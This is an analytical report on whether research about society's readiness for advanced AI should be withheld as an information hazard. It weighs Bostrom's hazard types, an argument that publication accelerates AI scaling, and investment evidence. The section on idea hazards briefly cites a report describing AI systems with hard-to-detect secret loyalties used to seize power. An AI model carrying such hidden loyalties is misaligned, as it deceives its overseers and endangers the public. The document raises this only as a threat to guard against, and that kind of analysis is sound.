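# Whether to withhold analysis of society's readiness for advanced AI: the information-hazard arguments for and against publication

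## What is an information hazard, and how can societal analysis be one?

Suppose a researcher has written a readiness framework, a document that says what a society needs in place before artificial intelligence (AI) of a given capability arrives, often with thresholds and a list of gaps, and must decide whether to publish it. Ministries, journalists and other researchers could use it to start closing the gaps. AI developers and their investors could also read it, and some people in the field worry that they would treat it as a guide to what to build and fund next. Advanced AI would then arrive earlier, and society would have less time to prepare.

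The debate takes its main concept from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom sets aside harm from false information, such as when a framework exaggerates how close some capability is and investors rush in as a result.

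The definition also leaves open how likely or how large the harm is. Bostrom catalogued ways knowledge can hurt people, but explicitly did not estimate how common or serious those harms are or how they compare with the benefits of information. Anyone basing a policy on the catalogue has to weigh these separately. A researcher who finds that a framework matches one of Bostrom's types has identified a risk of harm, possibly a tiny one. Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard, because people may invest too little in gathering and spreading information, even given its dangers.

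### Types of information hazard in AI policy

Bostrom classified information hazards both by the form in which information travels and by its effect. Data, idea, attention and template hazards are classified by form, and competitiveness hazards by effect, so a single document can pose several at once.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In AI policy, detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies are a fairly close equivalent. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considered what the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced models, should share with their counterparts abroad. Thurnherr placed these reports in the most sensitive category because a leak could expose a company's weaknesses and make it easier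 to steal a model.

An idea hazard can be dangerous without such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Societal analysis can contain such ideas. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize power, describes AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leaders. An official with bad intentions might first encounter either idea there. But the report also recommends that governments increase their oversight of the most advanced AI projects and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and it would be hard to argue for those precautions without describing the threat.

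Attention hazards are the most common type in policy work, because they involve information that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and a discussion that singles out the most potent ones shortens the search. Bostrom concluded that the better preparedness researchers focus on society's greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. Thurnherr applied similar reasoning to AI risk estimates, which could give a malicious actor who obtained them an incentive to break into a model.

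A template hazard is the danger created by a model that others imitate. Bostrom mostly had bad role models in mind, but also mentioned organisational structures and processes that one firm can copy from another. Policy frameworks are copied too. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method for assessing how well a country could withstand risks from AI. About a year later, *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) used that method "as a template" for assessing companies, with Microsoft as the trial case. This copying harmed nobody, but it would be harmful if a developer took a framework's capability thresholds as a list of targets. That possibility is central to the roadmap argument, the claim that a published readiness framework shows developers and investors what to do next and so hastens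 advanced AI.

A competitiveness hazard is the risk that information will strengthen a rival. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains an example, although it does not use Bostrom's term. METR, which evaluates AI models and developers, had inside access to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

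The researcher with the unpublished framework also worries about acceleration. Anthropic's stated concern was that other developers would speed up, while the researcher fears that the whole field will, whoever ends up ahead. Bostrom classed this separately as a development hazard, in which progress in some field of knowledge raises technological or economic capability, with bad consequences that do not depend on any existing rivalry. The distinction matters when a company cites acceleration as its reason for secrecy, because the secrecy may protect the company's lead as well as, or instead of, the public.

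Hiding information carries its own risks. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress a discussion often backfire, since an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. By the same reasoning, a researcher who announces that a framework exists but is too dangerous to release might draw more attention to its subject than publishing it would. Bostrom also noted that restrictions on information have often served special interests. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for information hazards can become "a cover for selective opacity" when nobody has settled who decides and by what criteria.

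### What a readiness framework contains

How much of this applies to a readiness framework depends on its contents. Gandhi and colleagues' Societal Capacity Assessment Framework adapts techniques that governments and researchers already use to judge resilience to disasters. Its users choose the qualities that make a society more or less resilient, then look for measurable indicators of each. The prototype covers the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical or biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues tried it on Australia using publicly available data.

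| Category | What it measures | Examples from the Australian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm | Cyberattack incidence of 30.5% among businesses with ten or more employees, against an OECD average of 19.53% |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding and recovering straight after a shock | A national cyber incident centre that operates around the clock; concerns that stockpiles of medical countermeasures are too small |
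| Adaptive capacity | Policies and other measures that reduce risk over the medium and long term | Only 15% of government entities met required cybersecurity practices in 2024; no duty on sellers to screen orders for synthetic DNA |

The trial produced no overall score. Gandhi and colleagues had not defined an ideal level of resilience and had no comparable figures for other countries, so they could not say whether Australia's results were good enough. They could only identify areas for improvement, including health stockpiles, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and the cybersecurity workforce.

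This looks like a mild information hazard. The figures were already public, so the data hazard is close to nil. The exercise adds a single list of weak points, which is an attention hazard of the kind Bostrom described. An attacker could learn from the list that Australian sellers need not screen DNA orders, but a health minister could learn the same thing and change the rule. An AI developer would learn almost nothing about how to build a more capable system.

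*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) organises the subject around the path by which AI causes harm. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could do damage, a first harm occurs, and further consequences follow. Society can intervene at each of the last three steps. It can avoid the harmful use by making it harder or more costly, defend against the first harm once the use has happened, and remedy the further consequences.

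Bernardi and colleagues' running example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff to gain access to sensitive files. The company can avoid the attack by making employees' contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise such emails and by letting very few people open the most sensitive files. It can also prepare a remedy in advance by keeping some false documents on its servers, so that buyers of the stolen material cannot trust it. Bernardi and colleagues sorted responses to election manipulation in the same way, with criminal penalties for interference as avoidance, tools that verify where a video came from as defence, and rerunning an election in an extreme case as remedy. They offered these as illustrations and made no claim about how likely the threats are or how well the measures would work.

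They also described adaptation as a continuing cycle in which society assesses the risks, assesses possible responses, then carries out the best ones and measures the results. The last step depends on shared understanding among governments, companies, academics, non-profit organisations and often the general public. An unpublished framework would contribute little to that understanding.

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities developers create and how those capabilities spread. This is a sensible way to compare protective measures, but the worry about publication is that the analysis itself might change which capabilities are created or how they spread. If a framework led developers to create a capability sooner, its benefits to preparedness would have to outweigh the lost time to prepare.

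Both of these differ from a frontier safety framework, which is an AI company's own policy on the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. The company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and takes precautions when one crosses a threshold. Bernardi and colleagues would call most of these precautions "capability-modifying" because they alter what a company builds, what the model will do, or who can use it. They wanted society to have adaptive measures as well, because developers become harder to control as training gets cheaper. They cited an estimate that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

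Frontier safety frameworks and readiness frameworks can inform each other. Gandhi and colleagues suggested that a developer might choose different safeguards for a country with weak cyber defences than for one with strong defences. Simons and colleagues came closer still to company policy by assessing a single firm, but they looked at how its products strengthen or weaken society's resilience, for example whether customers get monitoring tools that let them notice a failing AI agent in time. The difference in audience matters for the question of publication, though, because a company that publishes a frontier safety framework is announcing rules for its own conduct, while someone who publishes a readiness framework is advising people they do not control.

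### Why societal analysis differs from a pathogen sequence

A pathogen's genetic sequence, or an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in software), gives a reader with the right equipment and bad intentions part of the means to do harm. Societal analysis usually provides no such means. Nobody can break into a government agency by knowing that 15% of agencies meet their security requirements, or train a model by knowing that elections need better protection.

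Any harm therefore depends on other people's decisions. Someone must read the analysis, believe it, change a plan because of it and have the resources to carry out the new plan. If the feared harm is acceleration, the new plan must also bring about advanced AI sooner than developers would have done anyway. If any of these conditions fails, the harm does not occur. The analysis can also have the effect the author hoped for, if the reader who changes plans is a regulator.

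With a pathogen sequence, the fear is that someone who already wants to cause harm will acquire the means. Analysis of society's readiness for AI raises a different concern. AI developers and investors already have the means to speed up AI, and most of them intend no harm by it, but an analysis might give them a reason to do it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, argues that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. The claim is meant to persuade people to prepare for new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and other upheavals. A legislator might well react that way, but an investor who believed the same claim might see an extraordinary return from speeding up AI.

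Existing advice on openness tends to treat technical detail as more dangerous than other material. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) recommends that research organisations share what they learn with the public as far as possible. But it says a team that believes it has built a conscious system should generally withhold the full technical details, because other people could replicate the system and mistreat it. Thurnherr likewise listed evaluation standards, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about running an institute as things to share by default, and put model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in the most restricted group.

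Only part of a readiness framework falls on the safe side of Thurnherr's scheme, however. Its standards and definitions would, but risk estimates and capability forecasts belong to an intermediate group that calls for case-by-case judgement, and a framework that sets thresholds for future AI is likely to need both. A single document can also contain both technical and societal information, so an author has to check each part. For example, a chapter that explained which engineering obstacle was holding back a dangerous capability would be technical information even in a policy paper.

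Even then, a writer's estimate of harm will depend on a guess about how others behave, and such guesses change. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the author recalls believing that if a developer announced milestones towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, its rivals would race harder. The author now thinks the race is, to a significant extent, happening anyway. On this second view, the same announcement would do much less damage, because rivals would be racing without it.

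## How could publishing a readiness framework speed up AI scaling?

No single publication sets out the roadmap argument in full. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a 2023 post in favour of sharing more, noted that the arguments against sharing "have mostly not been laid out explicitly". The roadmap argument therefore has to be assembled from claims that different people have made about benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), safety evaluations and public warnings, and the result has five premises.

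1. A readiness framework contains something that people who build or fund AI could use, such as a capability threshold, a list of unsolved problems or a judgement about how soon a capability will arrive. An answer in *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the equivalent claim about benchmarks.
2. Some of those people learn something new from the framework, or begin to take a familiar idea more seriously. Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard covers the familiar ideas.
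3. They respond by scaling faster, which means spending more on computing power, data and training to make AI more capable, when they could have responded by taking more care. *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, a 2023 essay on raising awareness of AI, describes people reacting this way.
4. Advanced AI then arrives sooner than it otherwise would have, and nothing later cancels the effect. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a 2023 forum post, argues that even small early pushes have large consequences.
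5. The lost time does society more harm than the framework does it good. *In favor of accelerating problems you’re trying to solve*, a reply to that post, makes a similar comparison, though its author thinks acceleration can come out ahead.

If all five conditions hold, publishing the framework leaves society less ready than withholding it would. How plausible the conditions are depends a good deal on whether the framework's reader is a developer, an investor, or a rival watching developers and investors.

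### Thresholds and gaps as targets

A government can use a capability threshold in a readiness framework to learn which protections it needs by the time AI can do a certain thing. A developer could read the same threshold as a description of a product worth building.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. Some, such as helping a user acquire weapons, have few legitimate buyers, but most AI companies would like to sell two of the others, long-horizon planning and AI development (building new AI systems or making AI researchers much more productive). The paper recommends tests that cover a wide range of difficulty and ideally produce a numerical score, so that people can see when a model is getting close to dangerous. Engineers want the same features in the tests they use to improve a model's capabilities.

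In the Effective Altruism Forum answer, the writer thought benchmarks probably speed up AI slightly by giving companies clear targets, a top spot to compete for, and better tools to measure progress, and by encouraging investment. The writer also doubted that a test result would ever alarm the public enough to slow AI down.

Shevlane and colleagues identified four kinds of hazardous information that testing can produce. Results can show that a new offensive technology works. Developers can train a model on a dataset that testers wrote to detect a dangerous ability. Elicitation techniques, the prompts and extra training that testers use to draw out a model's hidden abilities, would also work for a malicious user. Researchers also sometimes make a model dangerous on purpose to study it, and that model is itself a hazard. A readiness framework normally contains no datasets, techniques or models.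 At most it reports or predicts results, and a threshold such as "AI that can run a cyberattack alone" doesn't include tasks that an engineer could train a model on.

Leading developers also have their own targets. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named an automated AI researcher by March 2028 as an internal goal, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. OpenAI would hardly have got the idea from a framework with a threshold for automated AI research. A reply in *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?* argued similarly that the big developers probably have plenty of internal tests, so public ones mainly let everyone else follow their progress. The argument is weaker for a late-arriving company, or a government planning a national AI programme, that has not yet decided what to build.

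The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment gives some idea of what a leading developer considers useful to its competitors. METR found some of it hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden. Anthropic also had commercial reasons for caution, but if it redacted roughly the right material, details of research inside a company help developers most, and people who write readiness frameworks rarely have those details.

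Lists of gaps are even less useful to an engineer, because most of the gaps are in government. A missing rule on screening DNA orders, for example, does not delay training runs. Investors are more interested in the gaps that delay sales, such as uncertainty over who is liable when an AI system makes a costly mistake.

### What investors might conclude

A readiness framework could encourage investors if it suggests that very capable AI is close, or that the political and legal obstacles to selling it are manageable.

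Shevlane and colleagues warned that publishing the results of dangerous-capability tests could "spur investment". They repeated the observation that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. But they meant spending on weapons programmes, offensive hacking and digital oppression, and did not extend the point to venture capital. A test result is also stronger evidence than most of what a readiness framework contains, because it shows that a system has done something, whereas a framework usually contains predictions about what future systems will do.

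Investors hear such predictions all the time. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* criticizes firms developing very large models for constantly asserting that AGI is months or weeks away. A readiness framework could still influence investors who trusted its authors more than the companies. A fund manager who discounts the companies' predictions might take notice when a cautious institute with nothing to sell tells ministers to be ready within three years.

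Whether a readiness framework encourages AI scaling by identifying obstacles depends on what kind of readiness it measures. Engineers use the Technology Readiness Level scale to rate a technology's maturity. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) discusses an extension with matching nine-stage scales for law, organisations and society. These scales mainly measure readiness to *adopt* a technology and identify what helps or hinders its adoption. An investor could use such a document to plan how to get a product past regulators and the public.

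*A Sociotechnical Readiness Level Framework for the Development of Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2024) criticises a scheme of this type, in which public acceptance should rise as a technology matures, until its use is "generally accepted and not questioned at all". Under this scheme, acceptance comes from public education or as a by-product of progress on regulation, without requiring changes to the technology. The paper instead calls for developers to consider social questions while they are still designing the technology. An investor who applied the criticised scheme to AI would see public opposition as a delay with a known remedy.

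Frameworks such as Gandhi and colleagues' instead measure whether a society could withstand the harm AI might do. They reassure investors less, and a framework that called for licensing or strict liability might scare investors away. Some investors do take an interest in documents about AI governance. *Integrating ESG and AI* (2024) presents a framework for assessing how responsibly companies handle AI, which researchers developed with investors, drawing on discussions with 28 companies. But using a framework to assess companies is very different from investing more in AI because of it.

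### How rivals could react to each other

Even if a developer learns nothing from a framework, it might speed up because it expects a competitor or a foreign government to react and wants to move first.

The 2023 essay on spreading messages describes how this can start. To make a friend care about the risks of AI, someone has to argue both that AI could soon be extremely powerful and that building it in haste would be dangerous. The friend grasps the first point but misses the second, which is harder to understand, and rushes to make sure the right people or countries build it first. The author had seen something like this happen in several significant cases, but did not identify them. The author worried most about governments, particularly national security officials, because they seemed preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries. This worry applies more closely to readiness frameworks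 than anything written about benchmarks does, because readiness frameworks are often addressed to governments, which must also be convinced that powerful AI may be near before they will prepare for it.

The essay's author also disagreed with the claim that efforts to raise awareness have done more harm than good by increasing investment in AI. Without those efforts the world might have more time, but almost nobody would know about the major risks or be working on them, which seemed worse to the author on balance. The author had already taken some precautions in publicizing a series arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. The series raised the danger of misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) before it discussed how soon such systems might arrive. The author also accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them out, expecting people who were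 already interested to treat the subject with more care.

Shevlane and colleagues described a similar reaction among companies. If developers shared test results before a release, competitors could learn that a product was coming and might rush out their own with less attention to safety. A company that discovered it was behind might also cut corners to catch up. As a possible remedy, the researchers suggested that developers promptly tell each other about alignment problems, in which a model fails to behave as intended. Developers would report a dangerous capability only when a model passed a threshold, which could be set high to avoid revealing details, and would share more once they released the model. A readiness framework rarely reveals how far ahead any company is, so it gives rivals much less to react to.

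The main objection to this worry is that rivals can't go much faster than they already are. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* takes the view that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. It also predicts that the Chinese government will find out about American AGI projects even if the American public does not, since the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. A company that is already buying every chip it can get cannot respond to a policy paper by buying more. It could still shorten its safety tests, though, so the worry remains even if rivals are already racing at full speed.

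### Investor feedback

Even a small push might matter if it set off further investment. In the loop this report calls investor feedback, analysis attracts capital, which pays for more capable AI, which then attracts more capital. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* (Todd, 2026) describes a version driven by sales, in which higher revenue funds more computing power and "keeps the flywheel going". By Todd's figures, the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when Todd wrote in 2026.

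A simple sum shows how much such a loop could add. It is an ordinary geometric series, not an established model of AI investment. Suppose a framework brings in an amount *x* that nobody would otherwise have invested, and each dollar invested induces *k* further dollars. The money arrives in rounds of *x*, *kx*, *k*²*x* and so on. If *k* is less than 1, each round is smaller than the last and the total is

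*x* + *kx* + *k*²*x* + … = *x*/(1 − *k*).

The values of *k* below are illustrative, not estimates.

| Assumption | Money in each round, for an initial $1 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.3 | $1, $0.30, $0.09, $0.03 … | about $1.43 |
| *k* = 0.8 | $1, $0.80, $0.64, $0.51 … | $5 |
| *k* starts at 0.8 and halves every round | $1, $0.80, $0.32, $0.06 … | about $2.19 |

The last row shows the effect of diminishing returns. Chips, electricity and experienced engineers are scarce, so later investment may raise prices more than it improves AI, and smaller improvements attract fewer new investors. It is uncertain how quickly returns will diminish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no diminishing returns in AI research at Anthropic strong enough to stop progress from accelerating further. Investors could lose enthusiasm even while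 research was going well, but the finding is a reason not to assume that *k* will fall quickly.

Todd's growth figures are not an estimate of the formula's *k*, because most of that revenue would have arrived whether or not anyone published a policy paper. The total also depends on *x*, which can be zero or negative. If investors learn nothing from a framework, *x* and the total are both zero. If a framework's call for regulation frightens away $1 million, the loop turns that into a loss of $5 million when *k* is 0.8.

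The rounds also take time. With *k* at 0.8 and one round a year, only $3.36 of the eventual $5 has arrived after four years, and the rest might come too late to affect when advanced AI appears. The sums may also be small next to what the industry already spends. Suppose a framework attracted $100 million and the loop turned it into $500 million. An industry spending $500 billion a year would spend that much in about nine hours.

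### Arguments against accelerating AI, and the replies

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, written by staff at the AI safety company Conjecture, makes the most direct case that small accelerations matter. It criticises people who deliberately make AI more capable in the hope of making it safer. Their work speeds up AI much more directly than writing a readiness framework does, but the paper's reasoning would apply to any acceleration. It rejects the excuse that somebody else would soon have done the same work. It argues that AI had few researchers at the cutting edge, so a discovery that looks obvious to one person may go unnoticed by everyone else. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to work through a problem in steps. According to the paper, this technique took a few years to become widely known outside a small circle around the game AI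 Dungeon, and developers then began training models to use it.

They also argued that progress often looks exponential at first, so a slight increase in AI capabilities now could bring catastrophe significantly earlier. If every safety researcher excused a slight increase, the increases would soon add up. Because making AI more capable already brings money and prestige, they wanted an overwhelming case before anyone did it in the name of safety.

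A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind objected to the mathematics. The "small" push on the post's graph moved AI ahead by between a third and a half of the time remaining before catastrophe. Under exponential growth, an early push brings the date forward no more than a late one. If AI capability doubles every year and some piece of work raises it by 1%, every later milestone arrives log₂(1.01) years sooner, or about five days, whether the work happens now or in five years. The absolute gap between the two curves keeps widening, so the push can look enormous on a graph even though the time saved stays the same.

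The authors replied that the graph was only meant to illustrate compounding, and gave another example. Suppose a discovery attracts $2 billion of investment in AI, which grows by 20% a year. After ten years it is worth about $12.4 billion, far more than if the discovery had come later. The commenter asked why anyone would measure the effect in dollars, and why the discovery would be worth the same amount later. The first question seems decisive for the roadmap argument, because that argument is about lost time rather than dollars.

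Another commenter thought early pushes might matter more under hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as AI improves. A simple model supports this. If capability grows in proportion to its own square, it approaches infinity at a definite date, and a 1% push brings that date forward by about 1% of the time remaining. That is 36 days if ten years remain, but only seven if two years remain. This kind of growth is harder to dismiss now than it was in 2023. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. But if advanced AI is now close, a push can no longer bring it forward by much.

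The reply post, *In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve*, instead considers how much society adapts in return. It argues that Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, posed little danger and did more than any theoretical argument to make people take AI's abilities seriously. It also gives historical examples of caution backfiring, such as fighting forest fires so aggressively that the risk of very large ones grows. These examples don't measure how much society adapted, but a readiness framework should do well by this standard because it encourages adaptation without itself adding any capability.

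Some people in the field would restrict much more than deliberate work on capabilities. They think almost any idea about AI is likely to help the people building it more than the people trying to make it safe, because the builders are more numerous and have far more money. Researchers, on this view, should share ideas only in private with trusted colleagues. This applies even to ideas that are already public, since more attention can spread them further, and to ideas the writer calls dangerous, since that also marks them as powerful.

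Several alignment researchers replied that this overrates ideas. They said people working on capabilities hear far more ideas than they can pursue and tend to ignore one until experiments or a respected researcher support it. Another respondent argued that if ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and both groups are equally good at capabilities work, moving every safety researcher into capabilities would speed up that work by only about a tenth. On this view, secrecy would do more harm than good if it slowed safety research by half. Supporters of secrecy answered that safety research can be disproportionately useful to developers. One sympathetic commenter added that making AI more profitable through research also changes what the market funds.

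Even the strict view allows some societal analysis. Its supporters favour writing that helps people make better judgements or helps developers see that their safety plans will not work. They might accept a framework that showed how unprepared society was, but probably not a forecast of which capabilities will arrive next.

### What must be true for the argument to hold

Publishing a readiness framework can speed up AI scaling only if readers who are able to speed it up learn something new from it. This condition is hard to meet, because leading developers and specialist AI investors follow the subject for a living. Ministers, legislators and general investors are more likely to learn something, and ministers and legislators are usually the intended readers. The case for withholding is therefore strongest when the framework reveals something that even specialists do not know.

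For publication to speed up scaling, those readers must also respond to what they learn by scaling AI. An official convinced that powerful AI is near could fund a national AI project, but could instead fund better defences against cyberattacks. A framework that leads with a dramatic forecast and leaves protective measures to an appendix makes the national project more likely.

The effect must also last, because a company that brings forward next year's spending may then spend less next year. One commenter on the Conjecture post imagined that AGI was a known number of years away and that pressing a button would instantly complete half of the remaining research. If a pause of half the remaining time followed, AGI would arrive on the original date. But the commenter added that this works only if the early progress attracts no extra investment and produces no new insights during the pause, and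 nobody can be confident of that.

Lastly, the lost time must outweigh the gain in preparedness. If a framework brought advanced AI forward by five days but led governments to put protections in place 60 days earlier, society would gain a net 55 days of preparation. Withholding the framework would have been better if it brought AI forward by a month and no government acted on it.

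## Does published AI analysis change what investors do?

No study appears to have isolated the effect of a readiness framework on investment, so the investor half of the roadmap argument rests on indirect evidence. This consists of a few cases where writing about AI seems to have affected investment, and research on how share and bond prices move around AI news. Some of this evidence is strong, but most of it concerns company announcements or essays by people who were themselves investing.

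### Essays and charts that attracted money

People who worry about publication often cite a February 2023 Twitter post by Sam Altman. Altman wrote that he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. According to Altman, Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

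Altman co-founded OpenAI, so he knows about its founding first-hand, but his claim about DeepMind is second-hand. He named no investor or sum. He also didn't distinguish Yudkowsky's published warnings from conversations Yudkowsky may have had with wealthy people.

Investors' actions after the publication of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* are much better documented. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay in June 2024. It argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that the American government should treat it as a matter of national security. That September, according to ForkLog, he founded a hedge fund with the same name. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and Daniel Gross, a co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence. The fund had $1.5 billion by October 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *How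 a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*) and $45 billion in capital by July 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*).

The link between the essay and the fund is documented, because the same person wrote the essay and turned it into the fund's investment thesis. It is harder to tell how much the essay influenced anyone else. The backers were also hiring a former OpenAI employee, and later investors could simply have followed the returns, which ForkLog puts at 47% after fees for the first half of 2025, against about 6% for the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Returns like these can also make a fund very large without much new money coming in.

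Its effect on scaling is even less clear. By March 2026 the fund was betting mainly on electricity and computing capacity rather than on the companies that build models (Fortune, 2026). Its holdings included the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Buying a company's shares from another investor gives the company no cash, although a higher share price makes it cheaper for the company to raise money. The fund also held options that would pay off if the shares of AI chip companies fell. These made up $8.46 billion, by face value, of the $13.68 billion of positions in a regulatory filing (*Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F*, 2026).

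The fund then lost much of this money. Roytburg, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that it had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. When AI infrastructure shares dropped in July 2026, lenders demanded more collateral, the fund sold shares to meet their demands, and the sales pushed prices down further. It survived with about $10 billion after the investment firm Citadel bought most of its public holdings at a discount. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026). Although the fund began with an essay about imminent AGI, for a few weeks it was probably making it harder for AI infrastructure companies to raise money. It soon rebuilt a substantial portfolio of AI shares and options, before another fall in October,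 according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*.

Venture capitalists have used METR's measurements in a similar way. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. Sequoia Capital's essay *2026*, published in January of that year, called the performance of AI agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on". It extended METR's trend, in which the time horizon was then doubling about every seven months, and predicted agents that could reliably do a day of expert work by 2028, a year of it by 2034 and a century of it by 2037. A progress report the following month (METR, 2026) noted that most of the tasks behind METR's original figures took people eight hours or less, so Sequoia's predictions for year-long and century-long tasks went far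 beyond the data. The trend has since steepened, and in November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

Sequoia used METR's chart in an essay, but there is no record of a deal that resulted from it. The firm had already invested in AI companies, including Harvey, a legal AI company the essay mentions, and could have used the chart to explain its existing strategy or to attract founders. The chart is also a measurement of AI capability, closer to a benchmark than to societal analysis, and a readiness framework that reprinted it would only draw more attention to it.

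### A bleak scenario and a fall in share prices

If optimistic writing about AI attracts money, bleak writing might drive it away. The best test so far is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay that Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, published on Sunday, February 22, 2026. The essay looks back from 2028 on an economy in which AI agents have replaced huge numbers of white-collar workers and consumer spending has collapsed. Kawa's *Software stocks crater as independent research piece details potential AI dystopian scenario* reports that Citrini called the essay "a scenario, not a prediction" and hoped it would leave readers better prepared. Writers of readiness frameworks have much the same hope.

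The S&P 500 fell 1% on Monday, February 23, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). A fund that holds software shares lost 4.7%. Traders were paying attention to Citrini's essay. Kawa found that by 11 a.m. in New York, the profile of Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, was one of the two most viewed on the Bloomberg Terminal, the data service that professional investors use.

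Other news was moving prices too. President Trump had just raised tariffs to 15%, and Anthropic had launched new coding tools. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) links IBM's 13.1% fall to those tools, which could help customers modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use. It links a 7.2% fall in American Express to the essay, which had named the company among those that AI agents might hurt. That makes the connection more convincing for American Express than for the market as a whole. But investors were already selling such companies before Citrini published the essay. The S&P 500 lost 1.6% in a similar sell-off on February 12 (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*), which was more than it lost after the essay.

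Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) treated the essay as one of several likely causes of the fall, which seems about right. According to Oninvest, Van Geelen told Bloomberg that the essay had set off investors who were already anxious, and that it would not have been free if the reaction had been foreseeable. In Bostrom's terms, the essay was an attention hazard, because it revealed no secret but probably led some people to sell shares.

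The episode is weaker evidence that bleak analysis slows AI. Investors sold software and payments companies because they feared that AI would work well enough to replace them. An investor who believed the whole scenario could reasonably have moved the money into chips and data centres, since the essay assumed an aggressive build-out of AI. A readiness framework that forecast mass unemployment might likewise frighten shareholders in the industries at risk without making AI developers less attractive. A forecast that AI companies would fail to earn back their spending would be more likely to discourage scaling. Doubts about returns on AI infrastructure brought down chip and memory shares in July 2026.

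### What event studies have measured

Single episodes like these can't show what prices would have done otherwise. Economists try to address this with event studies, which compare price movements around many dated news items with movements at other times.

The most careful study of how investors respond to AI, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), uses government bonds because their payments do not depend on any AI company's profits. If investors expect AI to make everyone much richer, or to kill everyone, they have less reason to save, and interest rates should rise. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

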